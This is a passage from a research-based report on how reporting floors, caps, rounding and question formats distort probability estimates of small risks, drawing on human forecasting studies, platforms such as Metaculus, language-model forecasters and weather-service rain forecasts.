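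One of the pollsters suggested that the two lowest buttons made small probabilities seem more acceptable. The conversion from ranges to numbers may also have contributed. When AI Impacts measured changes of opinion, it counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which gives about 11% for "5–25%" rather than the midpoint of 15%. If it used the same method to compare formats, that alone would lower the averages for buttons. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and does not explain how people came to see one format rather than another. Still, a coarse scale with a "<1%" option went together with lower stated risks, whereas a 1% floor can only raise them.

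Format also affects answers in the middle of the scale. Health surveys that ask for probabilities get many answers of "fifty-fifty". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found fewer of these answers with visual scales than with open questions. Where validity differed, answers on the visual scales were slightly more valid. People with good and poor number skills alike preferred the linear visual scale. These findings give survey designers a reason to use that scale, even though it fails for very small risks, as the sextuplets example shows.

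### When people learn how the payment works

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a payment rule that should make people report what they believe, whatever the format and even if they dislike risk. The rule turns the Brier score into a lottery. Someone who states a probability q for an event wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. As in Kiefer's method for quantiles, there is only one prize, so people have the best chance of winning if they report honestly, regardless of their attitude to risk.

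The participants were students in Pittsburgh, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn. It told the students the chance that the urn was red, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them to report that chance, so both the students and the researchers knew the right answer. The students could win $8, and the instructions in every version stated that the most accurate guess gives the best chance of winning.

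The versions gave students different amounts of additional information. One group saw the chance of winning under each color for any answer they considered. A second group saw the same figures and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third group got no figures. The last two columns of the table cover only rounds in which the true chance was not 50%.

| Version | False answers, all rounds | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward the nearer end |
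| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment figures | 41.5% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Payment figures and calculator | 32.5% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No payment figures | 21.7% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

So the students answered most honestly when they had the least information about how the payment worked. Nearly four in five answers were exactly right in the group that saw no figures, so most of the students can't have misunderstood the question. One of the 60 students in that group asked to see the payment rule afterwards.

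The figures make a moderate answer look attractive. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 80% wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Losing 5 points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, but it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is, and several students explained afterwards that they had chosen 50% for that reason.

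Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and offered people the list of lotteries at a known chance of red. A large majority did not choose the lottery that was best for them, and their choices again leaned toward the center. In another version, students received no figures in advance but saw their chances of winning after each round. False answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The rise fits the explanation only partly, because in the last two rounds 27.5% of answers about uneven chances moved toward the nearer end and only 8.7% toward the center.

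The pull toward the center can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see payment figures, the results matched the original study's finding that men were more overconfident about their rank, which helped explain why they competed more often. When participants saw the figures, their reports no longer showed this gap in confidence.

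The chances in the experiment ran only from 20% to 80%, so it did not test how people report small risks, where the temptation could well be stronger. Suppose the analyst who believes an accident has a 0.01% chance of happening is paid by this rule and may enter any number. If the accident happens, entering 1% instead of 0.01% raises the analyst's chance of winning the $8 from 0.02% to 1.99%. On average over both outcomes, it lowers the payment by less than a tenth of a cent. An analyst who finds that gain more striking than the loss would overstate the risk a hundredfold, even with no floor on the form.

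*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias toward the center, but it uses the original data rather than new participants. Payment rules are probably not the only cause of such a bias. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) asked people about a distribution in which every value was equally likely and found that reported beliefs clustered too much around the middle. They ruled out the payment rule, hedging and misunderstanding of the distribution as causes, and suspect that people tend to report values near the center of whatever range they face. If so, the choice of range matters even when nobody's belief lies outside it, and a form that runs from 0% to 10% should get lower answers than one that runs from 0% to 100%.

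An institution that grades its analysts could tell them that honest reporting is in their interest without showing them the formula, as in the version that worked best. But analysts whose careers depend on the grades may insist on seeing it. The institution could also leave out the payment. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared several payment rules with simple unpaid questions online. The theoretical advantages of the complex rules did not always lead to better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research center's summary of their experiment.

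### Errors near the ends of the scale

People also make random errors when they turn a belief into a number. Near 50% these errors tend to cancel out, but near 0% there is little room to err downward. Suppose people's answers are equally likely to be 3 points too low, exactly right or 3 points too high, and anyone whose answer would fall below 0% reports 0%.

| Belief | Lowest permitted answer | Answers | Average answer |
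| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 47%, 50%, 53% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 0%, 1%, 4% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 1%, 1%, 4% | 2% |

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, trace the name "end-of-scale effect" to 2014 work by Jonathan Baron and colleagues. The effect can make a group overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones on average, even if nobody in it is biased. The last row of the table shows that a floor makes this worse. The belief there is exactly 1%, which the floor permits, yet the floor raises the average answer from 1.7% to 2%. Scoring theory's implication that a floor has no effect on people whose beliefs it permits assumes that they report without error.

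Errors can have this effect even when no answer reaches the end of the scale. If people who believe a risk is 1% are equally likely to state odds that are five times too low, correct, or five times too high, their answers will be 0.2%, 1% and 4.8%, which average 2%, although the median is still 1%. This is one reason to summarize estimates of small risks by the median.

Baron and colleagues described a second cause of timid forecasts. People who feel they lack information mix their own confidence with the confidence the best-informed forecaster could have. The more information they think they are missing, the closer their forecasts stay to the middle of the scale. This adjustment reflects an analyst's judgment of their own ignorance, so the resulting number is less clearly a mistake.

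A user of forecasts can try to undo both effects by pushing the numbers outward. A common formula replaces p with

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where a γ above 1 moves probabilities away from 50% and a γ below 1 moves them toward it. With γ = 2, a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2% and a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%. Han and Budescu report that a γ above 1 improved the combined forecasts of more than 2,000 people in a geopolitical tournament. Experts needed less correction than other people, and medians needed less than averages. A 1% floor would interfere with this method, because the formula would turn every "1%" into 0.01%, whether the forecaster believed 1% or had merely hit the limit.

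Individual experts can instead be too confident. Han and Budescu applied a version of the formula to economists' forecasts in a European Central Bank survey, and worked out afterwards which γ would have given each forecast the best score. The median was 0.91 for about 10,400 inflation forecasts and 0.73 for about 9,700 unemployment forecasts, so more than half of these forecasts were too confident. For economic growth the median was slightly above 1. These results give some support to rules against extreme forecasts. But unlike a cap, which changes only the forecasts beyond it, a γ below 1 moderates every forecast in proportion.

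### Numbers and words in front of decision makers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics who favored vague wording had feared the opposite, because they expected officials to read too much into a precise number.

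When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers instead of words magnified their overconfidence, particularly among the least accurate. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training may correct this. A cap would also limit overconfident answers, but it would apply equally to good forecasters, who need it less. The experiments compared numbers with verbal assessments, so they don't show whether officials would react differently to "7%" than to "5–10%".

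### What readers make of official phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a scale of verbal terms much like that of the US intelligence agencies. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0–1%, so the scale extends down to 0%. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave five of the IPCC's phrases to 149 British adults and later asked what number each phrase stood for.

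| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading | Mean reading | Lowest and highest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10.3% | 0%, 95% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 26.5% | 0%, 80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47.3% | 2%, 100% |
| likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69.5% | 25%, 100% |
| virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 91.7% | 20%, 100% |

The median reader's interpretation was within the official range for the three phrases in the middle, but outside it and closer to the center for the phrases at both ends. A climate scientist who believes that an event has a 0.01% chance and calls it "exceptionally unlikely" is reporting honestly under the IPCC's definition, yet the median reader takes the phrase to mean 5%, which is 500 times the scientist's belief. The substituted report "1%" would have been wrong by a factor of 100, so an honest phrase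 can mislead readers who don't know the definitions more than a false number would.

Participants in the experiment also drew a lottery ticket that could win 200 pence, were given its chance of winning as a phrase, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Another 51 people did the same with numbers instead of phrases. For a ticket with an expected value of 150 pence, people told that a win was "likely" asked for 140 pence on average, while those shown "75%" asked for 154. The gap remained when Bodenberger and Thommes compared only people who had understood the phrase roughly as intended. They attribute it to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the exact odds.

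At the bottom of the scale, the numbers did not help. People who saw "1%" asked for an average of 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence, and those who read "exceptionally unlikely" asked for 76. The design may partly explain this, because the tickets came from an urn that held only ten, and some participants may have assumed that at least one would win. People with better number skills asked for much less. Still, the result suggests that giving lay readers a more precise small probability may not change how they act on it.

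Schneider and colleagues describe an international study of the IPCC's probability phrases in which people understood the phrases more accurately when the numbers always appeared beside them than when they had to look them up in a separate table. The US intelligence directive also puts its percentages in a separate table, and an analyst who follows it can write "remote" without a number. Schneider and colleagues also report that people overestimated the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines when they read only standard regulatory terms such as "very rare".

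### "Below 1%", "1%" and round numbers

No experiment appears to have compared how readers understand "below 1%" and "1%". The distinction between bounded and substituted reports depends on readers noticing the word "below" and interpreting it correctly. They might imagine a number just under the limit, such as 0.8%, and then the honest report would inform them hardly any better than the false one. They might also think the risk is practically zero, which would be a serious mistake if the analyst's estimate was 0.9%.

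Some experiments have shown readers exact risks below 1%. In one, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), eight randomly assigned groups saw a risk of dying of either 0.1% or 12%, written as a percentage or a frequency and marked on a linear or logarithmic scale. Schneider and colleagues cite the study as evidence that risks generally seem smaller to people as percentages than as frequencies such as "1 in 20". They suggest using frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. An office that replaces "0.1%" with "1 in 1,000" may therefore make the same risk seem larger.

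*Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable and Recalled Better When Expressed as Integers* (2011) describes an experiment with a health website in which participants rated on a six-point scale how believable their risk estimate was. They found whole numbers more believable than decimals and recalled them better, so readers do not seem to distrust whole numbers as crude approximations.

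People may find "3%" more believable than "3.1%" because they allow it a wider margin, or because they think less about it, so the result doesn't settle whether they take a round number as approximate. The answer matters little for a report that gives the floor as the estimate, because a reader who assumes that "1%" has been rounded to the nearest whole number will infer a range of 0.5% to 1.5%, which still excludes the analyst's 0.01%.

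### No experiment has randomized a floor or cap

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to report under an institution's floor or cap, and apparently no other study has. The closest designs each include only part of such a rule. FRI's follow-up changed the lowest example but let people go below it. The magnifier scale let people who had been answering on a coarse scale give lower probabilities, which is roughly like removing a floor. The buttons in the AI Impacts poll limited what people could enter, but the lowest button was an open-ended range rather than a false number.

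Together, these studies make it likely that people take the range of a form as a hint about which answers are reasonable. If so, a floor would also raise the reports of some people whose actual belief the form allows, because they would see 1% as "the lowest possible risk" and choose 2% or 3% for something slightly worse. But the evidence is indirect, and it cannot show how large the effect would be in an office where staff know the rule and discuss it.

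Most participants were students or members of the public who had never thought about the question before. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected the format to matter less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible and fits the finding that experts' forecasts need less correction. But FRI had not tried the "1 in X" question on either group when Karger gave his interview, and the effect on the public was so large that even a small part of it would matter. If the experts' median for human extinction fell by a factor of only 100, it would go from 6% to 0.06%.

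Incentives also differ. The students in Pittsburgh could win $8 and lost a few cents by being too moderate. A safety analyst is seldom paid by a score, but may lose a job over a report that turns out badly. That risk could make the analyst more careful to state an honest number, or more inclined to state a moderate one for self-protection. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser did study professionals, but the answers to their survey questions had no consequences for policy.

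Researchers could test the effect of reporting rules directly by randomly giving risk analysts one of three forms: one with free entry, one with a 1% floor, and one that offers "below 1%" as an answer. The questions could cover rare causes of death, for which the true rates are on record. A second group would then read the reports and decide whether to pay for protection, with some decisions depending on whether the risk exceeds 0.1% and others on whether it exceeds 2%. In 2024 Karger told 80,000 Hours about a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that already compares ways of asking for low probabilities. Data from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways give more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether this result would hold up.

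## Rescoring real forecasts after rounding and capping

Researchers can estimate how much a coarse scale worsens forecasting scores by taking forecasts from people who were free to enter precise numbers, rounding them, and comparing the scores before and after. Friedman and colleagues did this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

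Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell in. With three equal ranges, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They averaged each group's Brier scores on each question before and after rounding and calculated the percentage change, so a rise from 0.160 to 0.200 counts as a loss of 25%. The table gives the average loss across questions. The three-step scale represents "low", "moderate" and "high confidence". The two-step scale represents phrases such as "we judge", which convey little more than that a statement is probably true.

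| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | ICD 203 steps | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

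Rounding forecasts to the seven-step scale in the US intelligence directive worsened Brier scores by only about 0.001 points across forecasters as a whole. But the loss was statistically significant in every group and largest for the best forecasters.

### Why the best forecasters lose most

Rounding reduces accuracy only if it removes informative detail. If events that an untrained forecaster puts at 60% happen as often as those put at 70%, merging the two forecasts does no harm. Superforecasters' small distinctions more often matched real differences. When Friedman and colleagues sorted forecasts into seven equal ranges, rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores in every range, by 1.8% in the middle one and 85.8% in the two outermost.

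The percentages also look large because the original scores were small. Someone who states 2% for an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two steps, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but only 0.062 points worse. A few questions that superforecasters found easy can therefore dominate an average of percentage changes. A forecast of 25% or 75% never scores worse than 0.5625, so the 562% cannot mean that superforecasters' average score rose from 0.093 to more than 0.6. On the median question, their loss was 142% with two steps and 1.7% with the ICD 203 steps.

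In scoring theory, if beliefs are spread evenly, rounding to the ICD 203 scale loses about twice as much accuracy as rounding to seven equal steps. In the tournament, the ICD 203 scale lost less than the equal steps because people's forecasts clustered near 0% and 100%, where its steps are narrow. Nineteen percent of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Narrow steps at the ends leave broad ones for "unlikely" and "likely", so the scale made a majority of forecasts worse even though its average loss was smaller.

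The study contains some evidence in favor of limits. For forecasters as a whole, moving every forecast below about 14% to 7%, and every forecast above about 86% to 93%, improved the Brier score slightly on the median question and the logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many forecasters were evidently overconfident near the ends of the scale, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. But the same change made superforecasters' median logarithmic score 55% worse. An office that imposes a floor of 7% on everybody would correct its weaker forecasters but make its best ones less accurate.

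### Rounding after the fact

Friedman and colleagues had no group that reported on a coarse scale from the start. They point out that words would be hard to score, because nobody knows whether a particular "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%, and this is a good reason for rounding numerical forecasts instead. They also argue that the missing group matters little, since an analyst choosing between "likely" and "very likely" must first decide roughly where the judgment falls on the number line. This is doubtful, because an analyst with three options might stop thinking as soon as one seems right, and survey experiments show that the format of a question can change the answer a great deal.

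Researchers can more easily impose a scale before forecasters answer when the forecasters are language models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) includes prompts that restrict a model to eight values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 14.29 percentage points. A model that estimates a probability of 5% must answer either 0% or 14.29%.

The rounding method also assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its official range. Friedman and colleagues got similar results when they instead used the average of the forecasts in each range. Real readers interpret the phrases less accurately than either assumption allows. For example, the median reader took the climate phrase for 0–1% to mean 5%. The study therefore probably understates how much accuracy an institution loses by using words.

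For small risks, the treatment of zeros matters most. The ICD 203 scale starts at 1%, so Friedman and colleagues put forecasts of 0% into its lowest step. Before calculating logarithmic scores, they changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% to avoid infinite penalties. The "unrounded" forecasts in the logarithmic comparison therefore already had a 1% floor, so we can't tell from the study how much such a floor would worsen the score of someone who believes a risk is 0.01%.

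Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The losses were similar at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament and did not depend on easy last-minute forecasts, but nobody was predicting events several years away. The participants were volunteers, and most had a university degree, but education and skill with numbers did not predict how much precision a person's forecasts could support. One hour of randomly assigned training in probability increased that precision.

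Friedman and colleagues measured that precision by finding the smallest number of equal steps to which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average across questions was 6.1 steps, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 steps, each about 9 percentage points wide. Steps that wide may seem too coarse to justify forecasting 12% rather than 10%.

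### Losses too small to detect

In the essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues that this conclusion mistakes an undetected loss for no loss. Rounding to the nearest 10% caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for ordinary forecasters in the tournament, and neither did rounding to the nearest 5% for superforecasters. Lewis thinks that both groups probably did lose a little accuracy and that the tests were too weak to detect it.

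Rounding evenly spread beliefs to the nearest 10% causes an expected loss of 0.0008 per question, but chance typically moves the difference between the rounded and unrounded scores on a single question by about 0.024, nearly 30 times as much. One well-calibrated forecaster would have to answer about 3,000 unrelated questions to have an even chance of showing a significant loss, and the tournament had 380. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, because some of them round up where others round down, but does not eliminate it.

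Lewis adds that the losses grow as the steps get coarser and are larger for better forecasters, as one would expect if the effect were real. Rounding would be harmless only if people's beliefs came in a few fixed levels that happened to match round numbers. Superforecasters often choose values in between, such as 12%. If these values were meaningless, choosing them would be one of the few things superforecasters did worse than other people.

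The results for extreme forecasts are an exception to Lewis's claim that removing digits from an informative forecast certainly shouldn't improve it. Moving an overconfident 2% to 7% removes detail, but it also corrects a bias. Rounding to the nearest 10% doesn't correct that bias, because it turns 2% into 0%.

Some people accept that precision helps but think a 1% gain in the Brier score is too small to matter. They argue that a decision that changes when a forecast moves from 10% to 12% is too poorly supported anyway. Lewis replies that such a decision is a reason to study the question further, and that anyone without time to do so should still use the better number. Small errors also carry over into later calculations. If a charity estimates the value of preventing a famine by multiplying several guesses, rounding the chance of famine from 12% to 10% makes the final answer a sixth too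 low.

Lewis suggests stating the precise estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much the forecaster expects it to change. An analyst might write "12%, but after another five hours of work I would expect to move by about 6 points". This addresses the worry about false precision without discarding the estimate. It takes more words, and Lewis concedes that it would be excessive when telling a friend what time you'll be home.

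A round number already conveys some of this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, cites research showing that listeners usually treat multiples of 5 as approximations and that speakers use them to signal less commitment. In the tournament, 74% of forecasts were multiples of 5. But a reader who sees "10%" can't tell whether the forecaster means exactly 10% or somewhere between 5% and 20%.

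### Precision in log-odds

When precision is measured by counting equal steps, a difference of 5 percentage points counts the same everywhere on the scale. With steps that wide, 96% and 99.99999% fall into one category, just as 51% and 54% do. Some forecasters therefore propose measuring precision in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a scale in bits, on which a change of one bit doubles or halves the odds.

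| Change in the forecast | Percentage points | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.99 | 6.7 |

In log odds, a 1% floor shifts the report of an analyst who believes 0.01% by slightly more than a change from 50% to 99%. On an equal-step scale like the one in the tournament study, 0.01% and 1% round to the same value.

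An analyst can measure the precision of a set of forecasts by converting them to log-odds, changing them by a fixed amount, scoring them again, and finding the smallest change that makes the score clearly worse. Rounding is one way to change them, but it gives erratic results in small samples because it can happen to move a forecast towards the right answer. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50%, which improves the score of anyone who did worse than chance. Adding random noise avoids both problems if the forecasts are scored with the logarithmic score, because the curvature of that score means that noise symmetric in log-odds always makes the expected score worse. This is not always true of the Brier score.

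Somebody still has to decide how much worse counts as "clearly worse". The log-odds scale also has no endpoints, so it treats the step from one in a million to one in two million the same as the step from 50% to 33%. The first step would not affect a decision such as Levinstein's about fire insurance.

### Limits on forecasting platforms

Metaculus has accepted forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% since January 2023, when christian (2023) announced the change in *Predict 0.1%—99.9% With Decimal Forecasting*. The title suggests that users could previously enter only whole percentages, which would have made 1% the lowest forecast above zero. Users can now distinguish between risks below 1%.

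Metaculus combines its users' forecasts by taking a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If forecasts above 1% make up at least half of the total weight, a 1% floor doesn't change the median, though it would raise an average. But if most of the weight belongs to people who believe the probability is below 1%, the median will be 1% however low their actual estimates are.

The site's question on whether humans will be extinct by 2100 may be an example. *Fixed typos* (Sempere, 2021), an edit to a public collection of forecasts, recorded a median of 1% and an average of 8% for July 2019, and updated the average to 7% with the median unchanged. A 1% floor would produce this median if most users believed the probability was lower. But the median superforecaster also gave 1% in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which accepted answers of zero, so the floor need not be the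 cause.

Nobody seems to have compared Metaculus forecasts of rare events before and after the change. The comparison would need a great many questions, because among 1,000 events with a true probability of 0.5%, only about five would happen, and chance alone could easily make that two or nine.

For questions about quantities, such as a future price, Metaculus users draw a probability curve over a range of values. Metaculus adds a thin, even layer to every curve, which makes up about 1% of the probability on a question with fixed limits. It also restricts how sharply a curve can peak, though an earlier update had relaxed this restriction to allow curves three times narrower. The added layer protects users from extreme penalties without hiding the shape of their forecast. Similarly, EPRI's separate event for overlooked causes keeps the calculated probabilities in a nuclear risk model intact.

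### Clipping language models' forecasts

People who build or test language-model forecasting systems often limit probabilities in software. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing such systems, uses a floor of 0.1% when calculating the logarithmic penalty. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combines several models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions and clips the result to between 5% and 95%. The stated reason is to keep the logarithmic score finite, though a much lower floor would also do this. The main results were qualitatively the same without clipping.

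A 5% floor would matter more on questions about rare events. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 5% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score and 0.025 to the expected logarithmic penalty. A system with this floor could also never report a risk of catastrophe, including one caused by AI, below 5%.

Errors in the record of outcomes could justify some clipping. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* works out the best limits for a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly and a share η of the outcomes is recorded wrongly. Forecasts should then stay between t and 1 − t, where

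t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

If 1% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the best floor is about 2%, and if 5% are wrong, it is about 9%. A 5% floor would be right for an error rate of 2.6%, which is realistic, since the paper cites rates of 1–5% when an AI system looks up the outcomes. But the benefit is tiny. At an error rate of 1%, the best limits lower the expected logarithmic penalty of 0.51 by 0.0002.

The same paper shows why a test based on average scores can miss the harm that clipping does to forecasts of rare events. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but lowers the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks better. A developer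 who chooses a floor by its effect on the average score would hardly notice its effect on forecasts below 5%.

### Models that hedge and models that answer 0 or 100

Some language models make forecasts too close to 50% even when no rule requires it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising model resolves their disagreements. The models tended to hedge in this way. In one case, a model lowered its estimate from 62% to "an even 0.60". In another, it calculated a chance of more than 99% that a swimming record would stand, but forecast 97% to allow for unknown risks. Alur and colleagues suspect that the models learned this caution from training on human feedback, and found that changing the instructions did little to reduce it.

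Alur and colleagues corrected the forecasts with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same number and can also add a constant. Without the constant, it is the formula Han and Budescu used to push forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set the multiplier to √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 97% into 99.8%. On 498 questions from a standard test, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, where a floor or cap near the ends of the scale would have no effect.

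The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions scored 0.1110 and also improved with a multiplier of about 1.7. A fair comparison therefore applies the correction to both the system and the superforecasters. With both corrected, the system remained slightly ahead.

Other models need the opposite treatment. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from forecasting the overall completion rate for every trial. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130. When each model forecast a sample of 150 trials six times, DeepSeek's answer switched between 0% and 100% for 21% of them.

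Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148. An ordinary floor and cap would have helped much less. A model that answers only 0% or 100% and is wrong 22% of the time has a Brier score of 0.22. Clipping its answers to between 1% and 99% improves the score to 0.216, and clipping them to between 5% and 95% improves it to 0.20. The best fixed answers, 22% and 78%, bring it down to 0.172. A developer needs a record of the model's past errors to choose those limits, and can use the same record to correct the forecasts between them with Platt scaling.

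Developers can also train a model to report better probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model on different proper scores and tested them on 965 new questions. Every copy had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and calibration. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, so a developer who clipped their forecasts at 5% could lose some of the improvement.

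## Weather offices and banks: reporting rules in long use

Forecasters in the tournament studies could state almost any number, and researchers rounded their forecasts afterwards. Weather offices have published rounded chances of rain for decades, and anyone can soon check them against a rain gauge. Large banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and since 2007 many have used these estimates to calculate the capital they must hold, subject to a floor. A bank can hold less capital if it states a lower default probability, whereas a rain forecaster gains little from a number that is too high or too low.

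### Rain chances in steps of 10%

The National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product Specifications Document* (2020) sets out how the US agency's software turns forecasts into text for the public. The software rounds the chance of measurable precipitation (at least 0.01 inches at a given point) to the nearest 10%. Published values normally run from 20% to 100%, though forecasters may also use 10% for isolated showers and thunderstorms. In the published text, a word can replace or accompany the number.

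| Chance of precipitation | Word |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | "slight chance" or none |
| 20% | "slight chance" |
| 30–50% | "chance" |
| 60–70% | "likely" |
| 80–100% | none, so the text simply announces rain |

The software reports chances of rain only from 20% upward for the first forecast period, which covers about half a day, and usually only from 30% upward for later periods. A 24% chance of rain three days from now therefore rounds to 20% and disappears. Someone who knows the rule can read the missing number as a bounded report of "below about 25%", but most people probably conclude that it won't rain. Leaving out small risks makes them look like zero, unlike a floor, which overstates them.

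Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers with the weather at 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010. When the National Weather Service's website showed no number, they counted the forecast as 0% because they thought most users would. From April to September, the agency's forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Counting hidden forecasts of 10% as 0% can explain only part of this gap, since they would have to make up 60% of all forecasts to explain all of it.

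Bickel and colleagues attribute some of the agency's miscalibration to its use of 10-point steps. Its next-day forecasts of 40% to 80% would have been better calibrated if they were 5 points higher, as if "40%" stood for everything from 40% to 50%. Rounding to the nearest 10% shouldn't cause this one-sided error, so forecasters may have been rounding down or simply underestimating the chance of rain.

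One of the other providers, CustomWeather, published forecasts in steps of 1%. In most cases, rain was more likely after a forecast of, say, 34% than after one of 33%, so steps of 10% would have discarded information. But finer steps don't correct forecasts that are too low overall. CustomWeather's next-day forecasts for the warm season averaged 26.0%, while it rained on 32.4% of days, the largest bias in the comparison.

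### When "20%" meant 5.5%

The Weather Channel, a US television network and website, also published chances of rain in steps of 10%. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. It rained on 5.5% of those occasions, or about 270 times, rather than the nearly 1,000 that a 20% chance implies.

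Rounding can't explain why it rained only 5.5% of the time when the forecast was 20%. If "20%" stood for everything from 15% to 25%, it should have rained at least 15% of the time. Stating 20% when the right number is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score, while rounding to the nearest 10% never adds more than 0.0025. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, although they came in equally coarse steps.

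Bickel and Kim suspected the channel's editing software. Its meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the program apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. This would also explain why the channel's same-day forecasts gave a 10% chance of rain only 2,469 times, much less often than 0% or 20%. Bickel and Kim worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists to understand the process but did not test the explanation.

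Forecasters could also produce this pattern by deliberately overstating the chance of rain, because people may mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The study has no direct evidence of this motive. The effect on users is the same either way. A builder who covers fresh concrete whenever the chance of rain is above 10% would have covered it after every forecast of 20%, although the actual chance was about 5%.

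The overall bias later shrank. The channel's next-day forecasts for the warm season were 6.4 percentage points too high on average in the first study, but only 0.6 points too high in the larger study a few years later. Errors in both directions may have offset each other in that later average, since the channel's mid-range forecasts were now too low. When it forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time.

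### Avoiding 50%

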